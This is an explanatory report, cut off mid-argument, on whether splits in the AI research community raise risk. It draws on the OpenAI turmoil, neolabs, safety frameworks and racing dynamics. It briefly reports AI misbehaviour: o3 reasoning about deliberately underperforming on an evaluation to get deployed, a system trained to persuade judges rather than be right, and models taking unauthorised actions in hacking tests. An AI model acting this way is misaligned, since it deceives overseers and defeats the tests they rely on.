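# Would a fragmented AI research community be safer or more dangerous?

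## What a split in the research community means, and which risks it could change

A research community fragments when it splits into more organisations that share less staff, information and purpose. In artificial intelligence (AI), this tends to happen when senior people leave a large company, sometimes after a fight over who runs it, and start their own. On 5 August 2026, for example, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three longtime colleagues announced a company called Discovery Loop. Google's parent, Alphabet, reorganised its AI division the same day. By December, the new company had 43 people and $1.2 billion from investors, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026).

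It is an open question whether this kind of fragmentation makes serious harm from advanced AI more or less likely. The question is also ambiguous, because two people can agree that the field has fragmented but mean quite different events.

Dean left a frontier laboratory, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, as it makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few frontier laboratories.

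Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, names three older companies that set out to build advanced AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of their former staff have since founded neolabs, new AI companies that put research first. The distinction between the older companies and neolabs is partly one of age, since Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, as Axios noted in *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Companies that have released nothing are hard to rank, and some of the 29 may never train a model near the frontier.

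### Four things that can split

Researchers can spread over more employers. This is the easiest change to see, and a count of new companies measures little else. If thirty new laboratories all rent their computing power from the same three companies, those three still decide how large a model any of the laboratories can train, and each could cut off a laboratory that rents from it.

The real situation is close to that case. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver launched after leaving Google DeepMind, has a computing partnership with Google Cloud, as Kahn reported. Alphabet has a small stake in Discovery Loop and will be its first, though not exclusive, supplier of computing power, according to Newmoney's *Discovery Loop*. So Silver and Dean have left Google but still depend on it for computing power.

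Research agendas can diverge. An agenda is the set of problems and methods a group chooses, whether to make AI more capable or to make it safer. Researchers can split into separate organizations and still share an agenda. For example, ten researchers might leave one laboratory and found ten companies that all train the same kind of large language model (a system that learns from huge quantities of text) and check it with the same safety tests.

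Many founders do leave to work differently. TechCentral.ie reported that commercial goals at the large laboratories can limit researchers' freedom, and that start-ups offer more room for work outside the dominant language-model approach. Silver's company is betting on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. But researchers who use different methods can still share a goal. Kahn describes superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks, as the stated mission of neolabs generally. Using AI to automate AI research is a major focus across the frontier companies, and Dean's team wants to automate the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and evaluation, starting with machine learning itself. Researchers with different employers and in different countries can also share an agenda. *The 2026 Singapore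 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an attempt to set one for safety research, with priorities that range from testing a single system to assessing the risk of losing control of one.

Capability can spread to more actors even if no researchers leave their laboratory and the number of laboratories stays the same. If a company releases its best model as an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run it. Within a day, thousands of people could have a capability that only that company had before.

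Sometimes, though, researchers move without taking capability with them. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati co-founded, lost several researchers in January 2026, at least two of them to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the departures as a sign of how hard it may be for new laboratories to compete with established ones.

Finally, developers can stop holding the same safety norms, which are common expectations about what they must or must not do, whether or not a law requires it. For example, two laboratories might always have held back any model that fails a certain danger test, until the managers of one announce that they will stop because they no longer trust the other to do the same. Both companies then lose a restraint, even if their staff and models haven't changed and nothing has leaked. Equally, the founders of twenty new companies could all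 adopt the same rule in their first week.

### What a safety framework does

These norms have taken their most concrete form in the safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The developer names the dangers it will watch for, most often help with biological or chemical weapons, advanced hacking, and AI that acts on its own. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold and tests its models against that threshold before release. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards it listed in advance, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. People in the field call these rules if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues give roughly this example: if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use a weapon of mass harm, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model,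 and monitors that use in real time.

Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023. Sixteen promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although California and the European Union have begun to write some of them into law.

Two companies can both have a framework without sharing a norm. In the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's highest tier required a halt to further development until safeguards reached a set standard. Nvidia's highest tier required a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, which could be the company's own AI ethics committee. The number of published frameworks is therefore a poor measure of how far companies share norms.

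A resignation harms nobody by itself. Anyone who claims that a split is dangerous or protective therefore needs separate evidence that a change in the number of employers leads to one of the other changes.

### The harms at stake

Most of the safety literature focuses on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and somebody must have deployed them where they have the access and permissions to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Of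 the three conditions, rivalry between laboratories most directly affects deployment, because safeguards take time and money, and a developer who fears a competitor has a reason to skimp on them.

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capability to more actors, by theft, publication or imitation, and the resulting harm is misuse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a more recent expert consensus that AI progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

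The risk of a model being stolen depends only partly on the number of laboratories. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note on whether Western governments should centralise the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), separates two kinds of exposure. The number of security systems that might fail grows with the number of projects. The number of staff and buildings that an attacker might target grows with the projects' total size, so one large enough project could be more exposed than several smaller ones.

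Power concentration means that a few people use AI to gain decisive economic, political or military power. At the extreme, a small group uses its control of the best systems to take over a state and keep it. Forethought's note describes how a single project would make this easier. Fewer outsiders would have the technical skill to notice that someone had built a secret loyalty into a model, and no competitor would push the project to sell its best systems to others. A single, heavily guarded project may well be the best protection against theft, the previous harm, but it is also the arrangement a would-be dictator would choose.

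The last harm, which is easy to overlook, is that safety research can reach wrong conclusions. Every if-then commitment depends on someone correctly recognizing when its condition has been met. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A tester who used only the original levels would have seen perfect scores and reported that the agent had learned to look for coins. In another experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right without making it right more often.

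Newer models are also harder to test because they can often tell a test from real use. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model generated reasoning about whether to score badly on purpose to get deployed. Such a false result does the most damage when every laboratory relies on the same test. Whether a split helps therefore depends on whether the separate groups use different methods and still read one another's results.

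These harms can't be measured on a single scale. A split could make a dictatorship less likely but the theft of a weapon design more likely, so anyone who wants an overall verdict has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Compared with what?

Whether a split is better or worse depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the leaders of a frontier laboratory fall out and a third of its researchers leave to found four companies. If the laboratory would otherwise have stayed whole, under careful management and with a long lead (the gap in capability between the first developer and the second), the split looks like a loss. But it looks like a dispersal of power if the laboratory would instead have merged with its nearest rival, or if a much larger company would have absorbed the staff.

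Absorption is a realistic alternative. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* reports that in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the head of Microsoft announced that Altman and a group of OpenAI employees would join his company. Altman later returned to OpenAI. In *Boardroom Drama at OpenAI Portends a Looming AI Monoculture* (Berkman Klein Center, 2023), Maroussia Lévesque interpreted the crisis as a warning about concentration, the opposite of fragmentation.

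Comparing a split with everyone staying where they are is also often unrealistic. In the summer when Dean left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each hired a prominent Google researcher, according to the Reuters account that Infobae relays. A researcher who cannot found a company may instead strengthen a rival. The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Bruegel's *The turmoil at OpenAI reveals underlying structural tensions in the AI industry* suggests that the costs of the business may eventually eliminate smaller companies, so a field with thirty laboratories this year could have five a few years later.

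Forethought's note is one of the few analyses to state exactly what it compares. It compares one Western project with several, finds it "very unclear" which is better, and leans against the single project because of power concentration. This comparison is only partly useful here, because going from one project to three creates rivalry where there was none, while a leadership crisis today is closer to adding a thirteenth project to twelve. That might change very little, or a good deal if the new project is reckless.

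Some argue that a split raises the risk, because more competitors with smaller leads will hurry and more of them will hold something dangerous. Others argue that it lowers the risk, because a single dominant laboratory would have too much power and too few outsiders able to catch its mistakes. Still others think the number of laboratories is the wrong thing to watch, and focus instead on who controls the computing power and what rules bind its users.

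## How turmoil at leading laboratories has scattered researchers since 2020

OpenAI's history only partly supports the idea that turmoil at a laboratory splits the research community, which arguments about the dangers of a split usually take for granted. If the idea is right, a fight among a laboratory's leaders should send researchers to several places to work on different things. A quarrel at OpenAI in 2020 produced a single rival, Anthropic, which builds the same kind of model. The crisis of November 2023 came closer to merging laboratories than to creating new ones. Most of the scattering came months or years later, often for reasons that had little to do with the crisis.

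### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior roles at OpenAI in December 2020, as Hetzner recounts in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (2023). According to The Information, they disagreed with colleagues about how to run an AI start-up given the technology's pace and risks. Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* that Anthropic's founders had never clearly explained why they left, though many people believed they thought OpenAI was taking too few precautions.

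They also disagreed about who should be in charge. A New York Times report, quoted by Willison (2023) in *22nd November 2023*, says the future founders asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out and left after they failed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, later testified under oath about these years in a lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a lawyer reads out Sutskever's written complaint that Altman took no firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair but admitted that he did not know exactly what they were.

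Turmoil did cause a group of researchers to leave, but most of them went to a single employer. There they built another large language model using the same method, though perhaps under different safety norms.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman. The board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Robson, 2023, *Google-backed Anthropic's CEO declines OpenAI's offer for merger*). Resignations had shrunk the board to six, including Altman and Brockman. The other four (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) voted against Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered the move for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

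That weekend the board asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and he declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), which relied on two people briefed on the matter. Sutskever testified about a call on which Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. He did not know what the obstacles were, and the talks ended almost at once. He had opposed the merger, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed this, saying that she did not make the call happen and that Sutskever misremembered the other directors' views, according to Marketing AI Institute. Nobody in these accounts denies that the call took place.

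The board then approached other outside executives, including Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, before choosing Emmett Shear as interim CEO, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*.

By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the remaining directors resigned. Eventually 95 per cent of employees signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier, also signed. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

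Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI. Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match any employee's pay. Hetzner credits the threat of a mass exit with ending the dispute. Altman returned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, whom observers considered friendlier to investors, joined it.

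Scattering was never the most likely alternative to Altman's return during those five days. If the board had held out, much of the staff might have gone together to one of the largest companies in the world. If Anthropic had agreed to a merger, two leading laboratories would have become one. Either outcome would have left fewer independent laboratories. No one can know how many signatories would have moved, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. But the threat worked because so many people named the same destination, and the board would probably have worried less if the seven hundred had threatened to leave for different places.

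### What commentators expected

Some people predicted that week that OpenAI's researchers would scatter. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that if OpenAI failed, its teams would end up "everywhere" and competition would increase. Jason Schloetzer, a Georgetown University professor who studies corporate governance, thought a brain drain could derail OpenAI. He also thought splitting up its talent would slow innovation if keeping it together was as valuable as it seemed.

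On the Monday, when Altman seemed bound for Microsoft, Lee instead predicted in Understanding AI that OpenAI's best people would follow Altman and leave little of the company behind. He argued that this would do little to slow dangerous AI and would shift power to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety than OpenAI had under Altman.

OpenAI's staff did not leave en masse for Microsoft, and the company did not collapse. In August 2026, 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) still ranked OpenAI among the most advanced laboratories. That same month, The Indian Express (2026) described Google as trying to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lee's forecast fits Anthropic's rise worst of these companies, because Anthropic's founders were worried about safety.

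Lee's second prediction has held up better. Lee wrote that whether Altman stayed at Microsoft or came back, he would be more powerful than before, and nobody would be able to stop him from commercialising quickly. "Nobody" may be too strong, but the people who had tried to stop him certainly lost. Two of the directors who had opposed Altman were gone within days, and Sutskever was off the board as well. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

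Nathan Lambert was more hopeful in Interconnects' *OpenAI's shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us*, which he wrote while Altman was still negotiating his return. He argued that the pressure in the race between the top language-model companies had eased substantially. He saw no way the crisis could put OpenAI further ahead in the short term, and he expected departures to damage its ability to train models, partly because half its employees had joined since about April of that year and had little shared culture to hold them together. He did not expect the whole industry to slow, and part of his argument depended on OpenAI actually slowing down.

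OpenAI does not seem to have lost much. By August 2024 a former employee was describing a race among the largest companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and in 2026 The Indian Express called the race "frantic". Lambert was right that people would leave, but their departures didn't slow the race as he had expected. He had also concluded that governments did not need to commit to safety rules immediately, advice that could have been harmful because it relied on that slowdown.

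### The safety researchers leave

By mid-May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. William Saunders resigned in February and Ryan Lowe left in March. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe left in April, when OpenAI also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak. In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned as leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI then closed the team and said it would spread the team's work across its other research.

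Some of these people had disagreed with their colleagues for months. The letter that 95 per cent of the staff signed made OpenAI look united, but Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike, who would soon leave, all appear not to have signed it, though Leike did call on the board to resign.

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024, for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing", he said, and described people "individually giving up". This is the count of one former employee who had left four months earlier and could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. But the named departures are consistent with a loss on that scale. They include Collin Burns. In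 May, Transformer had listed him as one of only three researchers still at OpenAI out of the ten who had contributed to a Superalignment grants announcement.

The crisis was only part of the reason researchers left. Kokotajlo was already worried about OpenAI's culture and thinking of leaving before it, but he said the board's loss of its safety-focused members "sort of sealed the deal". Leike blamed his team's struggle to get enough computing power, despite OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of the company's supply, and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

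Some researchers who left joined an existing laboratory instead of starting something new. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reported that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took safety jobs at Anthropic. These moves regrouped researchers as much as they scattered them, because they brought senior safety researchers to a laboratory that already had many of their former colleagues.

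### From two start-ups to dozens

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which he announced in June 2024. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It raised $1 billion within four months. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, later invested $5 billion, bringing the reported total to $8 billion, according to the Economist figures that Singh cites.

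Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab the following February with about 20 former OpenAI employees. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* calls her exit amicable, though its timing raised questions about whether she disagreed with changes at the company. Her chief scientist was Schulman, who had worked for three rival companies in well under a year.

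Neither start-up kept its founding team together. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to Meta by October 2025, reportedly after Meta had failed to buy the company, and two more of its leaders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had failed to buy that company too. At H Company, which former Google DeepMind employees founded in France in 2023, three of the five co-founders soon left over what they called "operational differences". Some researchers who leave large laboratories for start-ups later return to large laboratories, so counting only new start-ups would overstate how far the field has scattered.

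By 2025, investors were backing new laboratories, or neolabs, faster than any crisis at an existing one could explain. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised a combined $23 billion. Slightly more than half had published any code, often just a research demonstration. If the total includes all of Safe Superintelligence's money, that company received about a third of it. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* gives larger figures, more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion, but it covers three years, and Radical Ventures invests in neolabs, including Discovery Loop. "Neolab" has no official definition, so neither count is precise.

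The new companies have varied aims. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence argues that language models can never reach superintelligence, because they only recombine what people have written. He wants agents to learn by acting in simulated worlds instead. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three of the DeepMind researchers Silver has recruited worked with him on AlphaStar, a system that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

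Others want to apply AI to science. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes a biology and materials science company that two former Anthropic researchers founded. Miles Wang left OpenAI to start a drug discovery company. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reported that investors were discussing a $2 billion valuation for the company before it had a name or a product.

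Some founders never worked at a frontier laboratory. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford when he started Flapping Airplanes, which draws on nature to find new ways to train models, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

| Company | Founders | Where they came from | Stated agenda | Reported funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
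| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and others | OpenAI (Sutskever) | Safe superintelligence as its only product | $8 billion | Singh |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and others | OpenAI (Murati) | AI that extends human will and judgement | $2 billion | Singh |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Google DeepMind | Agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds | $1.1 billion | Constantin |
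| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | Automated cycles of experiment, first in machine learning | $1.2 billion | The Indian Express; Infobae for funding |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta | Anthropic | AI for biology and materials science | $175 million, under negotiation | The Decoder |
| Not yet named | Miles Wang | OpenAI | Drug discovery | $200 million, under negotiation | Dina |
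| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector | Stanford University | New training methods inspired by nature | $180 million | Mint |

Of these founders, only Sutskever clearly left because of a leadership fight, though Murati may have too. Discovery Loop is a weaker example. Its four founders seem to have left on good terms, since Google took a stake in Dean's company and agreed to work with it on research. Demis Hassabis did give up the post of chief executive of Google DeepMind in the reorganisation that accompanied the company's announcement, but he became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was reportedly already running the laboratory day to day.

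OpenAI's executive departures in 2026 are a poor example of turmoil scattering researchers, because there was little sign of new research afterwards. More than a dozen executives had left by late August, according to 24matins. They included the chief operating officer, a revenue chief and the head of marketing, whose jobs were not in research. Some left for health reasons. Others left because Altman was cutting expensive projects and reorganising the company as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

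### Safety, method, control and money

Only a small share of the researchers who moved left over safety and said so. Leike and Kokotajlo are clear examples. Jacob Coxon did the same when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first. The Amodeis' concern about risk is hard to separate from their wish to run things themselves.

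Disagreement over method seems to explain more of the recent companies. Mint reports that many leading researchers think models such as ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, though the companies that make them dispute this. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs are instead developing world models, which approximate how objects and people interact physically. Palazzolo and Hornstein report in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* that investors have put billions of dollars into the two companies. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, concludes that people who back neolabs are betting that language models will level off, and adds that every such prediction so far has been wrong. FutureSearch admits that this explanation doesn't fit Discovery Loop well, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research.

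Disputes over control can drive people out of small companies as well as large ones. Verdict attributes the departures from H Company to investors having too much say over its direction. The role of money is harder to assess because departing researchers rarely give it as their reason. But leaving is clearly easier when investors will value a company at $2 billion before it has a name.

It is hard to tell whether Sutskever left OpenAI over safety. Verdict reports that he resigned because he disagreed with its commercial direction, and the website of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, emphasises safety. Under oath he gave neither reason. He said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company, and that Safe Superintelligence existed to do "a new and different kind of research". That testimony puts him with Silver rather than Leike. But when he testified he still had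 a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had some reason to be tactful. Any count of departures over safety therefore depends on which account of his resignation is accepted.

### A theory of why spin-offs happen

The economists Klepper and Thompson (2009) studied this pattern in older industries in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*. They collected the histories of leading spin-offs (companies whose founders had worked for another firm in the same industry) in cars, semiconductors and lasers, and found that many began when senior people disagreed about technology or management and lost the argument.

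Their best-known example is Fairchild Semiconductor, an early leader in computer chips. Eight employees of another company, Shockley, founded it in 1957 after a dispute over silicon transistors and management. Fairchild then produced 24 spin-offs. Two groups left in 1961 because Gordon Moore, its head of research, had not recognised the full potential of the integrated circuit. In 1968 Moore left, frustrated that Fairchild could not turn its research into products, and co-founded Intel. A year later Fairchild's head of marketing clashed with a chief executive hired from outside, and left to found AMD. Many of the lesser-known spin-offs failed, according to the Computer History Museum, but their employees quickly found other work nearby.

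To explain such cases, Klepper and Thompson built a mathematical model in which a number, *x*, represents a firm's strategy. The best value of *x*, called *θ*, is unknown. The firm is worth *A* − (*θ* − *x*)², so its value falls as *x* moves away from *θ*. Each manager estimates *θ* from his own evidence and what colleagues report. The firm sets *x* to a weighted average of these estimates, giving more weight to influential managers. A manager leaves when the squared difference between his estimate and *x* is at least *k*, the cost of starting a new company.

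Suppose an engineer prefers 10 and the firm settles on 7. The gap is 3, and its square is 9. If starting a new company would cost 12, he stays, because 12 is more than 9. If a new chief executive then ignores him and moves the firm to 6, the squared gap rises to 16 and he leaves. He would also leave without a new chief executive if generous investors cut the cost of starting a company to 8, which is less than 9.

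People who share their evidence honestly should eventually agree, so Klepper and Thompson have to explain why disagreement lasts in their model. They assume that one manager has better information than his colleagues realise. His colleagues therefore give his view too little weight, while he goes on trusting it more than theirs.

In the model, a manager's chance of leaving jumps as soon as he loses influence, and it can keep rising for a while before it falls. This roughly matches what happened after the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when Sutskever lost his board seat and left six months later. Something similar happened in the car industry. Olds Motor Works forced out its founder, Ransom Olds, in 1904, and he started a competitor that year. Two more of its senior people left in 1906, and another two left in 1909 and helped found Hudson.

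Klepper and Thompson also found that successful firms produce more spin-offs than weak ones, which fits the prominence of OpenAI and Google. Researchers scattered while OpenAI was succeeding, and investors paid a great deal for people who had contributed to its success. Palihapitiya had wrongly expected them to scatter because OpenAI failed.

The cost of starting a company may matter most in the 2025 and 2026 wave of new laboratories. A researcher who has disagreed with his employer for years can afford to leave when an investor offers him a billion dollars, even without a boardroom crisis. If cost is the main factor, the number of new laboratories reflects investors' willingness to fund them at least as much as conflict inside the old ones.

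The theory fits the safety departures less well. In the model, everyone wants a more valuable firm and disagrees only about how to get it. Leike's dispute was over what OpenAI's core priorities should be, so more evidence about which strategy was most profitable would not have settled it. The model also assumes that unhappy managers either stay or found a company, but Leike and Schulman went to an existing rival, and others later returned to the laboratories they had left.

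The model also makes a more awkward assumption, that the manager who leaves knows better than his colleagues, so it is no surprise that his company does well. An AI researcher who leaves to pursue a neglected idea may be wrong that it will work, or right about that but wrong that it is safe. Klepper and Thompson also ignore competition between a spin-off and the firm its founders left, to keep the mathematics manageable. That may be reasonable in a theory of why people quit, but people who think a split in AI is dangerous worry most about that competition.

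## The case that a split raises risk

People who fear a split usually begin by arguing that a company well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model or fix a fault and still be first. If its researchers leave and help others catch up, it could lose its lead by stopping. These critics add that a split would leave more companies that could each cause a disaster alone, more that would have to join any agreement, and fewer safety researchers at each. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and some have much better support.

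### What a lead buys

Suppose a laboratory is twelve months ahead of its rivals and finds that its newest model sometimes deceives its testers. If a fix takes six months, the laboratory can complete it and still release first. With a lead of only three months, the same work would put it three months behind. Its managers might then decide that caution would do more harm than good, because the first very powerful model would come from a company that had skipped the work.

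Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that countries striving to reach AGI first risk a race to the bottom on safety. But they are writing about the United States and China, which have no government above them. A government could impose the same delay on all the laboratories in its country.

A split at the front-runner shrinks its lead if the people who leave start a company that catches up, as Anthropic's founders did, or join the runner-up. If they leave to work on drug discovery, the front-runner may slow down a little, but it has no new competitor. If the runner-up splits instead, the front-runner's lead may grow.

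A company can also use its lead to go faster. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building systems they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A long lead would ease the fear, but the commercial pressure would remain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and investors who pay that much will expect growth whether or not a rival is close.

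A short lead doesn't rule out a pause either. Although they were competing hard, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026, after their models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. So competitors can stop briefly after a scare, but it's less clear that they could stop for the six months in the example. Game theorists have built formal models of that choice.

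### Coxon's argument

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. In posts quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed "no one else will act responsibly".

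On this account, a company can be careful and sincerely frightened and still hurry because it has a low opinion of its rivals. Sharma and Monalisa likewise conclude in a newspaper column that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* traces the problem to the companies' origins. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep DeepMind from winning, and a later group set out to keep OpenAI from winning. If that is right, founding a new laboratory out of distrust gives every existing laboratory another rival to distrust.

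Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, was mostly making a prediction. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In a WIRED interview summarised in Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026), he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, so he had little to gain from attacking the company, though he still has a stake in OpenAI.

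Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That supports Coxon's description of what people at Anthropic believe, but it is not evidence that they would slow down if they had fewer competitors.

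Coxon gave a reason to doubt that they would. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Two companies are enough to create the fear of OpenAI, and people at a single American laboratory could still fear China. His argument therefore counts most strongly against splits that produce a serious rival, as the one in 2020 did, and much less against a twentieth neolab, unless that company gets close to the frontier.

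### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to prevent "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

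The clause would work like a planned reversal of a split. The company in second place would stop competing and help the leader, which could then proceed more carefully. That would end a race between two companies, but in a race among twelve, ten would still be chasing the leader, and the progress of the company in third place would determine how much time the leader had. Two rivals might also both qualify for help. And OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

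By 2026 it was unclear whether the promise still held. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* and did not include it. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the company would no longer step aside. That may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI still had the Charter, including the clause, on its website in mid-August and does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise. But in a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work.

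Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies could do that and still compete afterwards. It would be unwise to count on OpenAI honouring the older and much more demanding promise. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said his Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". If they are right, the promise's two-year trigger could be close.

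### The unilateralist's curse

More actors can be more dangerous even if none of them is racing, because one can cause harm even if the others decide against taking the risk. In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm, and they multiplied into the country's most reviled pest.

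Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate a general problem. Suppose *n* actors can each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, whose value to the world, *V*, is unknown. Each actor estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Suppose *V* is actually negative. An actor will go ahead by mistake if his error pushes his estimate above zero. Call the probability of that *p*. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

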